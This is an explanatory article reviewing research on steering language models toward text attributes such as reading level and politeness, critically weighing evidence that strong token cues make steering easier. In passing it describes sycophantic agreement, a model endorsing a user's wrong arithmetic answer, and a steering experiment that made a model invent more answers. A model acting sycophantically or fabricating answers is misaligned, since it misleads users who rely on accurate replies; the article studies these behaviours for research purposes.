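# Why some attributes of language-model text are easier to steer than others: token cues and separability

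## What does it mean to steer a model toward an attribute, and when is an attribute separable?

Steering a language model means changing how it behaves while it generates text, without retraining it. An attribute is a property of the text that someone wants to control, such as the reading level of news summaries for beginning readers or the politeness of a support assistant dealing with angry customers. Some attributes are much easier to steer than others, and research from 2026 suggests this is because the easy ones show up in particular words. "Steering" covers several quite different operations, and researchers use "separable" in more than one sense, so both terms need defining before that explanation can be judged.

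### From tokens to text

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model may split "walked" into two tokens, "walk" and "-ed". The split depends on the model, and OpenAI warns in its documentation that a leading space or a change in capitalization can also alter it. "Please" at the start of a sentence and "please" in the middle can therefore be different tokens, and a method that counts tokens or makes them more likely will treat the two as unrelated.

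Most language models are autoregressive, which means that they write one token at a time from left to right. Given the text so far, the model computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

$$P(v) = \frac{\exp(z(v))}{\sum_{u} \exp(z(u))}$$

Here $z(v)$ is the logit of token $v$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities (sampling), appends it to the text and starts the next step. Because of the exponential, the difference between two tokens' logits determines the ratio of their probabilities. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely.

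Masked diffusion language models, the common kind, instead start from a row of masked positions, as *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026) describes. The model predicts a token for every masked position at once, the software keeps a few of the predictions (usually the most confident ones), and the model runs again with those in place, until no mask remains. The model can therefore choose a word near the end of a sentence before one near the beginning, and the later word can influence the earlier one. It generates long texts one block at a time, with dozens to thousands of tokens per block. In the simplest version, a filled position stays filled, but many current systems can mask a token again and replace it. Google's Gemma Diffusion starts from random tokens rather than masks and can revise any of them.

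### Prompt, activations, logits

The simplest way to steer a model is to put an instruction such as "answer politely" in the prompt. This works well surprisingly often. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods on two of Google's Gemma models, and prompting beat every other method tested. But prompting gives only indirect control. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model may appear to follow an instruction while its text lacks the requested property, and a prompt has no setting that directly increases the property's strength.

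Activation steering does have one. While processing a token, each layer of the model computes a long vector of numbers, its activations; in a small model such as Gemma 2 2B the vector has 2,304 entries. To build a steering vector, one collects texts that have the attribute and texts that lack it, records the activations $h$ at a chosen layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

$$\mathbf{v} = \bar{h}_{\text{with}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without}}$$

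Here $\bar{h}_{\text{with}}$ is the average of $h$ over the texts that have the attribute, and $\bar{h}_{\text{without}}$ the average over the texts that lack it. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, used 50 texts of each kind. During generation one adds the vector to the activations at that layer:

$$h' = h + \alpha \mathbf{v}$$

The multiplier $\alpha$ is the steering strength, and a negative value steers the model away from the attribute. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes suppressing an unwanted trait this way with a "persona vector", a steering vector for a personality trait.

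Prompting also changes the activations, since they depend on the text the model is given. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) treated the effect of a prompt as an intervention on the activations. They found that a prompt changes the activations a lot at some tokens and very little at others, whereas the formula above adds the same vector at every token.

The remaining place is the very end of the computation, between the logits and the softmax. One adds a bias $b(v)$ to the logit of each token one wants to favour:

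$$z'(v) = z(v) + b(v)$$

OpenAI lets developers do this on supported models by setting a bias between −100 and 100 for any token they name. Naming tokens by hand is tedious, and An and colleagues automate it with a score table, which uses word counts from labelled texts to give each token a number for how strongly it marks the attribute. At each step, their method takes the model's 100 most likely tokens, picks the half with the highest scores, and adds 1.5 to their logits. This multiplies each chosen token's odds relative to the tokens without a bias by about 4.5. If only one token received the bias, a probability of 10% would rise to about 33%.

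For diffusion models, An and Han (2026), in *DLM-SWAI*, let the bias grow with the score:

$$\tilde{z}_i(v) = z_i(v) + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{clip}(s(v), -\tau, \tau)$$

Here $s(v)$ is the token's entry in the score table, $\lambda$ is the steering strength, and clipping caps the scores at $\pm\tau$ so that a few extreme tokens do not dominate. The subscript $i$ stands for a masked position. The bias is the same at every masked position, regardless of what the user asked or what the sentence is about. Only the model's own logits carry that information, and the bias can outweigh them.

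Steering has little effect if it is too weak and ruins the text if it is too strong, which researchers call over-steering. In an example from Fan and colleagues, a model steered toward emojis at a suitable strength defines machine learning and adds an emoji or two, but at higher strengths it produces only emojis. Across their 1.4 million steered texts, the success rate rose with strength and then fell. The range of useful strengths varied a great deal between targets, so comparing attributes at a single fixed strength can be misleading.

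### Attributes with strong cues, weak cues and no cues

A polite request often contains "thanks" or "please". Such words are token cues, tokens much more frequent in text with the attribute than in text without it. In *A computational approach to politeness with application to social factors*, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues (2013) had five people rate the politeness of each of almost 11,000 requests from Wikipedia and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. The average request scores 0 on their scale, and the standard deviation is 0.7. Wikipedia requests that expressed gratitude averaged 0.87, and 78% of them fell in the politest quarter. Requests with "please" in the middle of a sentence averaged 0.49, but those with "please" at the start, as in "Please do not remove warnings", averaged −0.30, so the effect of even an obvious token cue depends partly on its context.

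Formality is harder to tie to particular words. "We cannot obtain the parts until May and will therefore be late" is slightly more formal throughout than "We can't get the parts until May, so we'll be late", but no single word makes the difference. Formality is therefore a diffuse attribute, meaning one with many weak token cues and no strong one. *A Review of Text Style Transfer using Deep Learning* (2021) reports that formal language has no unified definition. It lists length and passives as small signs of formality, and contractions, abbreviations and short words as small signs of informality. *Casual as an Anchor* (2026) treats formality as a continuum with an ambiguous "casual" zone in the middle. On this view, a text's position depends on how often it uses words that, unlike "here" and "you", don't rely on the situation for their meaning.

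The differences in frequency can be slight. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) measures formal register in model output through six components, including Latinate vocabulary. Nouns built from other words, such as "decision" from "decide", made up about 5.5% of the words in responses on subjects such as life expectancy and 3.5% in responses on less topical traits, a difference too small to notice in one sentence but clear over several pages. Some of the signal may lie in grammar rather than vocabulary. *Syntactic Patterns and Stylistic Functions in Narrative Prose* (2026) describes a 1988 study in which the linguist Biber analysed 67 features across 23 spoken and written genres and found that grammatical categories cluster into dimensions of register largely independent of what the words mean. But grammar also affects which tokens appear. Analysts of style routinely compare the frequencies of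 function words such as "of" and "which", as *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer* (2025) explains, so word counts can still detect a diffuse attribute.

If a user says they believe that 18 − 12 is 5 and asks for the model's view, and the model replies that it is 5, *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) calls the reply sycophantic agreement. The paper counts only problems that the model solves correctly under a neutral prompt, which rules out errors from ignorance. If the user had said 6, the agreeing reply would have had the same form and been correct. Sycophantic agreement is context-dependent because it lies in the relation between the reply, the prompt and the facts, so no list of words can identify it. Truthfulness is also context-dependent. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*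 (Braun, 2026) gives the example "The world is flat", in which no single word marks the sentence as false.

Everyday labels do not match these divisions. Vennemeyer and colleagues also study sycophantic praise ("You are fantastic"), which is expressed largely through wording, so "sycophancy" covers both an attribute with strong token cues and one with none.

### Two meanings of "separable"

An and Han call two reading levels "separable at the token level", meaning that different tokens mark them. More generally, token separability is how well token frequencies alone distinguish text with an attribute from text without it. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues trained a politeness classifier using only counts of single words, and it distinguished the politest quarter of Wikipedia requests from the least polite quarter with 80% accuracy. People reached 87% and guessing would give 50%, so word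 counts covered about four fifths of the distance from chance to human performance. However, the test left out the middle half of requests, where even people disagree. Some of the cues were also specific to Wikipedia, since the same classifier reached only 64% on Stack Exchange.

Other researchers use the same word for a property of the model's internal states. Braun's "separability" describes how far apart the activations of positive and negative examples lie along the steering vector. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, use several measures, the simplest of which is a signal-to-noise ratio:

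$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\|\mathbf{v}\|^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^{+}) + \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^{-})}$$

Activation separability is a ratio. The numerator is the squared length of the steering vector, which is the difference between the average activations of examples with and without the attribute. The denominator adds the spread of each group around its own average. The ratio is high when the two groups are far apart relative to their spread.

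An attribute can have one of these properties without the other. Sycophantic and genuine agreement can look identical in the output, yet Vennemeyer and colleagues found them almost perfectly distinct in the middle layers of Qwen3-30B. The AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen example with the attribute scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it, was above 0.97, where 0.5 is chance. This is possible because the activations at the end of a reply carry information from the whole conversation, including the user's claim, which a count of the reply's tokens leaves out.

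Two sets of activations can be linearly separable and still overlap along the direction that steers the model. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) illustrates this possibility and calls the link between detection and steerability an open question. An and colleagues instead use "separability" for how well a judge can tell classes of text apart, while Vennemeyer and colleagues call behaviours "causally separable" when one can steer either without changing the other. "Separable attributes are easier to steer" can therefore mean several things, and evidence for one meaning is not automatically evidence for the rest.

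### Inducing an attribute and detecting it

Inducing an attribute means making a model produce text that has it, while detecting one means telling whether it is present in something that already exists. One of the two main tools for detection is a judge, a language model that labels or grades finished text. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026), for instance, uses GPT-4o-mini to rate formality from 0 to 1. Steering experiments rely heavily on judges, so their reliability matters. Fan and colleagues compared their judge with human annotators on 600 steered texts and obtained a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement.

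A probe is a small classifier that works on the model's activations, typically by computing $\mathbf{w}^{\top}h$, a weighted sum of the entries of the activation vector $h$. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) point out in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that the same direction $\mathbf{w}$ is a probe when one multiplies it with the activations and a steering vector when one adds it to them. A direction that works well for one purpose may not work well for the other. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B about real and invented entities, such as the capital of "Norlandia". A probe distinguished the two kinds of question without error. But when they steered with the difference between the mean activations for the two groups, hoping the model would refuse more questions about invented places, it made up more answers.

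In May 2026, An and Han claimed that steering success depends on the separability of the target attribute, and that classes with stronger token cues are "easier to induce and recognize". They based this on logit steering of two masked diffusion models. By separability they mean separability in tokens, and a judge or human readers recognise the class from the text, without a probe. "Classes" are the values that one attribute can take, such as polite, neutral and impolite, so the claim applies more directly to comparing polite with neutral text than to comparing politeness with another attribute, such as sycophancy.

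## What is the evidence that strong token cues make steering easier?

An and Han steered two diffusion models toward three reading levels and three degrees of politeness, then compared how well steering worked for each of the six classes with how strongly particular tokens marked that class. Their method, DLM-SWAI, biases the logits according to a score table.

For reading level, An and Han used the collection from *OneStopEnglish corpus* (Vajjala and Lučić, 2018), which came from a website for adult learners of English. Teachers had rewritten 189 articles from *The Guardian* at three levels, Elementary, Intermediate and Advanced. The three versions of each article cover the same story, so differences in word frequency mostly reflect style rather than topic. For example, the Advanced version of one article describes a Dutch law "tackling" drug tourism, while the Intermediate version uses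 "to prevent" and the Elementary version "to stop". For politeness, An and Han used the Wikipedia requests that Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues collected, divided into Polite, Neutral and Impolite.

### From word counts to a score table

The method begins by counting. For a class $r$, such as Elementary, $c_r(v)$ is the number of times token $v$ occurs in texts of that class, and $N_r$ is the total number of tokens in those texts. The other two classes, pooled, give $c_{\neg r}(v)$ and $N_{\neg r}$. To each token's count the method adds a small imaginary count $\alpha_v$, so that no logarithm becomes infinite when a token never occurs in one of the groups. This gives the smoothed counts

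$$x = c_r(v) + \alpha_v, \qquad y = c_{\neg r}(v) + \alpha_v$$

and the smoothed totals $X = N_r + \alpha_0$ and $Y = N_{\neg r} + \alpha_0$, where $\alpha_0$ is the sum of the imaginary counts over the vocabulary. The raw result of this one-versus-rest comparison is a difference of log-odds:

$$d_r(v) = \log\frac{x}{X-x} \;-\; \log\frac{y}{Y-y}$$

Each fraction is the token's odds, meaning its number of occurrences divided by that of all other tokens combined. An and colleagues used the same kind of table in an earlier method for autoregressive models, and set $\alpha_v$ to 1% of the token's total count across all classes, with a minimum of 0.01.

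A token that occurs three times in one class and once in the others could owe its lead to luck. The method therefore divides the difference by its approximate standard error:

$$s_r(v) = \frac{d_r(v)}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{x}+\dfrac{1}{y}}}$$

The result is a z-score, the number of standard errors between the observed difference and zero. (The symbol is $s$ because $z$ already stands for a logit.)

Suppose a class contains 100,000 tokens and the other two classes together contain 200,000. A common token occurs 300 times in the class and 200 times elsewhere, and a rare one occurs 3 times and 2 times. Both are three times as frequent in the class as elsewhere, and $d$ is about 1.08 for each. But the standard error is 0.09 for the common token and 0.90 for the rare one, so their z-scores are 11.9 and 1.2. The common token's z-score is about ten times as high because it occurs a hundred times as often.

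The formula comes from political science. In *Fightin' Words*, Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008) looked for the words that distinguish Democratic from Republican speeches in the US Senate. When they ranked words in speeches on abortion by the difference in proportions, common words such as "to" and "the" ranked highest. When they used log-odds alone, obscure words rose to the top, such as the stem of "bankruptcy". Dividing the log-odds by their standard error gave a more sensible list, with Republicans talking about babies and Democrats about women, although Monroe and colleagues thought that "the", "of" and a few other function words still ranked too high.

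A z-score therefore depends on both how much the frequencies differ and how much text they were measured on. A high score means that the class almost certainly uses the token more than the others do, but the difference may be small.

### From scores to text

DLM-SWAI clips each token's score to between −8 and 8, multiplies it by the steering strength, and adds the result to that token's logit at every masked position.

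An and Han used a strength of 0.7 for LLaDA-8B and 0.5 for Dream-7B, two masked diffusion models trained to follow instructions. The largest possible bias on LLaDA-8B is therefore 5.6, which multiplies a token's odds relative to an unscored token by about 270. Tokens typical of the other classes have negative scores, so the bias makes them less likely.

These biases are large compared with the differences in word frequency behind them. "Of" scores 5.34 for Advanced, which raises its odds against an unscored token about 42-fold on LLaDA-8B. The whole collection has about 384,000 words, and "of" normally makes up 2 to 3% of English text. In a collection that size, a score of 5.34 means that the Advanced articles use "of" only 10 to 15% more often. The bias reflects confidence that "of" marks Advanced text, and the formula doesn't tie it to how often an Advanced text should contain the word.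 The model's own logits have to keep "of" out of places where it makes no sense.

The bias also affects the order in which the model fills in the text. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025) describes LLaDA's decoding algorithm, which keeps the most confident predictions first and never changes them. DLM-SWAI computes confidence from the biased logits, so a cue with a high score tends to be chosen and fixed early, and the model then fills in the remaining positions around it.

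At high strengths, the bias overwhelms the model's own preferences. When An and Han steered a neutral question about an arcade game toward Polite at a strength of 2.0, the output began "for you please" and then repeated "for you" over and over. These words dominate because their scores are so high. In the score table that An and colleagues publish for the same data, "for", "please" and "you" score 9.31, 8.69 and 8.20. All three exceed the cap of 8, so if their scores in An and Han's table are similar, each receives a bias of 16, which multiplies its odds by almost nine million. Clipping thus gives the strongest cues the same bias, and little separates them except the model's own preferences, which are negligible next to the bias.

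Accuracy, the share of outputs that the judge assigned to the intended class, kept rising with steering strength even as the text became incoherent. High accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee usable text, and the judge can evidently classify an incoherent string of polite words as polite. An and Han chose strengths of 0.7 and 0.5 because those were the largest at which each model still wrote coherently.

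### Results against prompting and activation steering

The comparison covered 200 randomly sampled outputs, which OpenAI's GPT-5-mini sorted into the three classes. Outputs were limited to 128 tokens for reading level and 32 for politeness. The two baselines were an instruction in the prompt and activation steering, which added a direction computed from contrasting prompts throughout denoising.

For reading level, DLM-SWAI beat the stronger of the two baselines by 16.0 percentage points on LLaDA-8B and by 35.0 on Dream-7B. For politeness the margins were only 0.8 and 7.9 points. Activation steering did worse than prompting in three of the four cases.

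The text mostly stayed fluent at the chosen steering strengths. An and Han measured perplexity using Llama 2, a separate language model. Perplexity is lower when the text is easier for that model to predict. For reading level on Dream-7B, perplexity was 47 with DLM-SWAI, 92 with prompting and 150 with activation steering. On LLaDA-8B, prompting was slightly better, at 40 compared with 43 for DLM-SWAI.

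The advantage of token steering over prompting does not track cue strength. Politeness has very strong token cues, yet the token bias added little to what a prompt achieved. An and Han's explanation is that models can already write politely when asked, while a reading level requires suitable words and grammar throughout a passage. That is plausible, but it makes the advantage over prompting a poor measure of how easy an attribute is to steer, because an attribute with obvious cues may be easy for every method. The evidence for separability therefore has to come from differences between classes of the same attribute.

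### Six classes and their cues

Steering toward Elementary worked much better than steering toward Intermediate or Advanced on both LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B. Among the politeness classes, Polite was the most reliable to steer toward and Neutral was the hardest. To explain this, An and Han counted the tokens in each class's score table with z-scores above 2, 3 and 5, and recorded the highest score. The counts below are for LLaDA-8B, and Dream-7B's are nearly identical.

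| Class | Tokens above 2 | Tokens above 3 | Tokens above 5 | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary | 206 | 88 | 23 | 13.67 |
| Intermediate | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3.12 |
| Advanced | 183 | 42 | 6 | 6.95 |
| Polite | 158 | 53 | 14 | 11.91 |
| Neutral | 70 | 15 | 1 | 6.08 |
| Impolite | 193 | 49 | 9 | 10.09 |

Within each attribute, the class that is easiest to steer toward has the highest peak, and the hardest has the lowest. Elementary's strongest cues are common words, led by "people", "very" and "they". In one example, An and Han gave the model a long question about what the word "Amazon" brings to mind. When steered toward Elementary, the model wrote "When people talk about Amazon, they think about different things", which contains two of those three cues. When steered toward Advanced, it kept the question and most of the original wording.

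An and Han also checked whether the classes share cues. They computed the Jaccard overlap between the top-scoring tokens of each pair of reading levels, which is the number of tokens two lists share divided by the number of distinct tokens across both. Elementary and Advanced had no tokens in common, even among the top 1,000. Intermediate and Advanced overlapped most, and An and Han think this is why the two are easy to confuse. But their overlap for the top 100 is only 0.020, or about four shared tokens. Only four Intermediate tokens score above 2, so nearly all of its top 100 could be there by chance. The collection itself gives better evidence that the two levels are close. Vajjala and Lučić matched sentences across versions and found an average similarity of 0.90 between Intermediate and Advanced, 0.85 between Elementary and Intermediate, and 0.77 between Elementary and Advanced.

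Three people then tried to identify the reading levels of steered texts. They identified Elementary correctly in 91.7% of cases, Intermediate in 56.7% and Advanced in 60.0%, compared with about 33% for guessing. Their agreement with one another was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa (which corrects for chance agreement) of 0.483.

The format made the test easier, though, because the annotators saw three texts at a time and knew that each set had one text of each level. Someone who always identified the Elementary text and guessed between the other two would score 50% on both, on average. The average scores for Intermediate and Advanced are not far above that, and individual scores varied widely. One annotator got 85% on each, while another got 30% and 35%. The sample was probably small as well, since every individual score is a multiple of 5%, as it would be with 20 sets of three.

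Readers could clearly tell Elementary from the other two levels, as we would expect from the cue counts. The test cannot show whether Advanced, which has 42 tokens above 3, is easier to recognise than Intermediate, which has one. Once an annotator has picked out the Elementary text, the other two answers are either both right or both wrong, so the scores for those two levels will be close.

### Grammatical words as cues

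Elementary and Advanced differ in the kind of cue as well as its strength. The top five cues for Advanced are "being" (6.95), "as" (6.72), "by" (6.34), "out" (5.97) and "of" (5.34). The endings "-ed" and "-ing" and the word "which" also score above 4.5. These cues belong to constructions that advanced writing uses more, such as passives, participles and relative clauses, and hardly any of them are tied to a topic.

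An and Han argue that this lets a bias on single tokens change whole clauses. For example, a half-finished sentence might begin with "The forest" and end with "loggers", with four masked positions in between. If the bias leads the model to commit "by" just before "loggers", the other three positions almost have to hold a passive verb, such as "is being cleared". "Being" is also a cue for Advanced, so the bias favours it too. An autoregressive model could still produce the passive, but it would have to choose the verb before it reached "by", so "by" could not influence that choice.

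Results from the reading-level collection fit this account. Vajjala and Lučić trained classifiers to tell the three levels apart. A classifier that used sequences of one to three words was right 61% of the time. One that used sequences of two to five characters was right 77% of the time, close to the 78% reached by a classifier that used 155 linguistic measures. They suspect that the short character sequences capture prefixes and suffixes. Token-based scores can capture some of this information too, because models often treat endings such as "-ed" as separate tokens.

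There is also independent evidence that the order in which a model commits tokens, or makes them permanent, can change an attribute. In *Token Commitment as a Control Surface for Steering Masked Diffusion Generation*, Aigueperse, Buurmeijer and colleagues (2026) changed only the rule for which predicted token to commit next, not how the model predicts tokens. At each step, they deleted each provisional token in turn and measured how much this lowered a score for the target, such as sentiment or subjectivity. They then let the model commit tokens based partly on confidence and partly on this contribution to the score. Giving contribution more weight made the text show the target more strongly but also raised its perplexity. This held on LLaDA with and without activation steering, and a sentiment test on Dream-7B gave the same pattern.

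Committing a cue early can thus matter in the models that An and Han used, but it is unclear whether this explains their results. They point out that DLM-SWAI did better than activation steering, but the two methods differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of order. A direct test would apply the bias when choosing tokens and not when choosing positions.

### Other explanations for the pattern

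An and Han conclude that cue strength "predicts steerability", but they don't report a correlation coefficient, and six classes would be too few for a reliable one. Pooling the six would not be meaningful either, because z-scores grow with the amount of text. The reading-level collection has about 384,000 words, while the Wikipedia data consist of 4,353 two-sentence requests, so Elementary's 13.67 and Polite's 11.91 are on different scales. That leaves two rankings of three classes. If steering difficulty were unrelated to the highest z-score, both rankings would match completely by chance one time in 36, so a complete match is suggestive but still weak support for a general rule.

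Impolite fits the rule less well. It has more tokens scoring above 2 than Polite (193 versus 158), yet it is harder to steer. This counterexample isn't decisive, because about 2% of tokens would score above 2 by chance if the scores were normally distributed, which adds many accidental cues in a vocabulary of thousands. Polite has more tokens at the higher thresholds, but only by 53 to 49 and 14 to 9. These differences seem too small to explain why Polite is easier to steer.

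The nature of the cues may matter more than their number. An and colleagues list "Thanks", "help" and "please" among the strongest tokens for Polite, and "why", "not" and "did" among those for Impolite. Thanking someone is polite in nearly any request, but "why" is rude only in some, for instance when it introduces an accusation. An and Han's example of Impolite output includes the question "Why are you considering learning an additional language?", which contains the strongest cue but is hardly rude. A word's position also matters. "You" in the middle of a sentence is a cue for Polite, while capitalised "You" is a cue for Impolite. This fits the finding of Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues that requests opening with "you" ("You've reverted yourself") come across as less polite than average. A bias on single tokens can put "You" into the text, but the rest of the sentence has to make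 the accusation.

The judge, GPT-5-mini, may also have contributed to the gap between Polite and Impolite. When An and Han tested it on 200 of the original requests, it recognised 59% of the Polite ones and 51% of the Impolite ones, so even authentic impolite requests would have scored lower. It recognised 86% of the Neutral ones, so the poor results for Neutral are unlikely to come from the judge missing neutral text, which strengthens An and Han's case about Neutral. For reading level, the judge was told to choose the lower level when in doubt, which favours Elementary over Advanced.

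A more serious problem is that the hardest class of each attribute is the middle one. A word that occurs 30 times per 10,000 words in Elementary text, 20 times in Intermediate and 10 times in Advanced is an excellent guide to reading level. But when the method compares Intermediate with the other two classes pooled, the rates are 20 and about 20, so the word's score is close to zero. Whenever word frequencies rise or fall steadily along the scale, almost all the scores for a middle class will be close to zero.

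A middle class is also harder to hit for reasons unrelated to tokens, since a text can miss it in two directions. People also find the middle hard to judge. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues found that all five annotators agreed on whether a Wikipedia request was polite or impolite for 62% of the least polite quarter of requests and 51% of the most polite quarter, but for only 8% and 3% of the two quarters in between. Being in the middle could therefore cause both the weak cues and the poor steering, without the weak cues causing the poor steering.

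The tokens listed in the table for a middle class may be of little use. In An and colleagues' table, the top tokens for Neutral are an opening angle bracket and "url", probably remnants of links in the Wikipedia discussions. They distinguish neutral requests in this collection, but adding them to a sentence would not make it more neutral.

The method also gives stronger cues a larger bias, because the bias is proportional to the score. On LLaDA-8B, the strongest cue for Intermediate gets a bias of at most 2.2, which raises its odds ninefold, compared with 270-fold for the strongest cue for Elementary. An and Han used one strength per model for all classes, so they steered less strongly toward the classes with weak cues. A higher strength for Intermediate might improve its results, or it might only amplify accidental cues. The experiment does not show which. Scores are also clipped at 8, so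 the peaks of 13.67, 11.91 and 10.09 all become 8 before they reach the model, and the difference between Polite's highest score and Impolite's has no effect on the output.

The best evidence that steering relies on token cues comes from an experiment by An and colleagues on an autoregressive model. They kept the steering procedure the same but shuffled the scores among the tokens. Accuracy fell by 28 to 46 points for the reading levels and by 25 to 36 points for the politeness classes. When they steered toward Elementary with the score table for Advanced, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 9.5%. The effect therefore depends on which tokens receive the bias, and a general disturbance of the logits cannot explain it.

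That shows that token cues can cause an attribute to appear. Testing whether classes with stronger cues are easier to steer would require many more classes and equally well-tuned steering for each. Cue strength already seems to be only part of the answer. The gap between classes was smaller in the autoregressive version, which gives every favoured token the same bias, and toxic text was hard to induce in LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B despite cues as obvious as swear words.

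## Does the difficulty lie in the attribute, the steering method or the model?

The toxicity result means that weak token cues cannot be the only reason steering fails. One class can also be harder to steer than another because of how researchers divide the attribute into classes, how the method turns scores into a bias, or how the model was trained.

### How a middle class loses its cues

Pooling the other two classes hides many of a middle class's cues, which could be found by comparing it with each class separately. Suppose a word occurs once per thousand tokens in Elementary text, twice in Intermediate and three times in Advanced, and each level has 100,000 tokens. The word's pooled score for Intermediate is zero, but without smoothing it would score 5.7 against Elementary alone and −4.5 against Advanced alone.

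The distinguishing feature of Intermediate text is a moderate rate of many such words. A bias with a fixed sign cannot set a moderate rate, because it makes a word either more likely everywhere or less likely everywhere. Applying the Advanced table weakly might produce Intermediate text more reliably than applying Intermediate's own table.

An and colleagues' score table for reading level shows the effect. "By" scores 6.1 for Advanced but only 1.8 for Intermediate. The three strongest Intermediate cues are "However" (3.0), "m" (2.9) and "bn" (2.6). The last two are probably newspaper abbreviations for "million" and "billion", which the Elementary articles tend to spell out. A bias toward "bn" does little to make a text moderately difficult. The paper's example of steered Intermediate text contains "eponymous" and "audacious", which few teachers would leave in a simplified article.

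A method can steer toward Neutral by making polite and impolite tokens less likely. "Thanks" is frequent in polite requests and "why" in impolite ones, so both probably have negative scores for Neutral. An and Han counted only tokens with high positive scores, so their count may understate how much guidance the Neutral table contains. Neutral was still the hardest politeness class to induce.

Attributes also differ in how strongly the source text influences them in a rewrite. An and colleagues grouped steered rewrites by the class of the source text. If the source had no influence, about a third of the rewrites from each reading level would have stayed at that level. Instead, the judge placed 61.7% of the rewrites of Elementary texts in Elementary and 68.6% of the rewrites of Advanced texts in Advanced. For politeness, the shares were much closer to a third. An and colleagues think that reading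 difficulty is tied to content, while a writer can change the politeness of a request by changing a few words. This difference lies in the attributes, so no score table can remove it.

### Scaling the push by the score

Because DLM-SWAI pushes hardest where the cues are already strongest, part of the gap between its classes may only reflect how hard it pushed.

SWAI, the earlier method for autoregressive models, applies the same boost for every class. At each step, it adds 1.5 to the logits of the higher-scoring half of its 100 candidate tokens, whether their scores are 12 or 0.2. DLM-SWAI at a strength of 0.7 gives a boost that large only to tokens that score at least 2.14, and at most four Intermediate tokens in the whole vocabulary do. Most of the 50 tokens that SWAI boosts are weak cues for Intermediate, but their effects add up. If those 50 tokens start with 50% of the candidates' probability,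 the boost raises their share to 82%.

An and colleagues tested SWAI on two sizes of Llama, Meta's family of autoregressive models. For each target level, the table gives the percentage of steered texts that the judge assigned to that level. The last column gives the percentage of the original, human-written articles that the judge classified correctly.

| Level | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 1B | Original articles |
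|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary | 87.6 | 72.0 | 99.5 |
| Intermediate | 77.4 | 60.7 | 84.1 |
| Advanced | 88.6 | 80.7 | 84.7 |
| All | 84.5 | 71.1 | 89.4 |

Intermediate is still the hardest level, but on the larger model it trails Elementary by only 10 points. Much of that gap may come from the judge, which mislabels 16% of genuine Intermediate articles. Intermediate scores 7 points below the genuine articles at its level, Elementary scores 12 points below, and Advanced scores slightly above. If cue strength determined how well steering works, Elementary, which has by far the strongest cues, should have come closest to the score of its genuine articles.

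Results were lower in another set of runs, in which the model freely continued one or two opening sentences. The larger model reached 78.1% overall and 68.4% for Intermediate. Intermediate and Elementary were each about 16 points below their ceilings in these runs, so the claim that Elementary does worst relative to its ceiling is not robust, though neither set of runs supports the opposite claim.

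An and colleagues also report a higher figure for each class, such as 91.7% for Elementary. This figure also counts as correct every text aimed at another level that the judge kept out of Elementary, so random guessing would score 56%. Their test with the wrong score table used this figure as its starting point, but the fall to 9.5% is large even when measured from 87.6%. Vocabulary counts also show that the scores matter. SWAI raised the share of tokens distinctive of the target level and lowered the shares for the other two, while an instruction in the prompt hardly changed any of them. According to An and colleagues, SWAI was also more accurate than prompting and earlier logit-based methods.

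It would be tempting to conclude that an equal bias cures the problem of weak cues, but too much else differs between the two studies:

- SWAI ran on autoregressive models, DLM-SWAI on diffusion models. In diffusion models even the decoding schedule affects the result. Aigueperse and colleagues found that changing how many tokens the model commits at each step shifts the balance between the target attribute and fluency.
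- SWAI boosts only tokens that are already among the 100 most likely. DLM-SWAI has no such filter and can boost an implausible token.
- SWAI's texts could run to 650 tokens for Elementary, 800 for Intermediate and 1,000 for Advanced, while DLM-SWAI's stopped at 128. Longer texts give a judge more evidence, which helps most where the levels differ by small shifts in word frequency. Unequal limits could also give the level away.
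- An and colleagues name GPT-4o as their judge, and An and Han name GPT-5-mini. Yet both papers print identical validation figures, down to the judge's average confidence, so one of the labels is probably wrong.

Braun, Mucsányi and Bahrainian (2025) tested the form of the bias more cleanly in *Logit Reweighting for Topic-Focused Summarization* by keeping the favoured tokens fixed. To focus news summaries on a chosen topic, they represented each topic by 25 words and their variants, then tried three ways of making those tokens more likely in Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B.

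Adding a constant to the topic words' logits worked well up to a point, but with constants above 10 the summaries consisted almost entirely of topic words. Multiplying those logits by a factor was the worst option. Gemma's logits are mostly negative, so a factor above 1 made the topic words less likely, while on Llama it made them more likely. The operation itself is flawed because its effect depends on the logits' zero point. That point is arbitrary, since adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The third method raised a topic word to the top only if the model already gave it more than a threshold probability. It increased topic focus with no measurable loss of quality. The evaluation used automatic measures on at most 50 articles, but it shows that identical cues can give good or bad results depending on how a method uses them. SWAI's restriction to likely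 candidates follows the same logic as the threshold.

The model also matters. With the same method, Llama 3.2 1B was 13 points less accurate than Llama 3.1 8B. In An and Han's experiments, Dream-7B scored 65.5% on reading level and LLaDA-8B scored 56.5%, even though Dream-7B was steered less strongly. Its advantage was largest on Intermediate and Advanced, the levels with the weaker cues.

### Toxicity has strong cues and is still hard to induce

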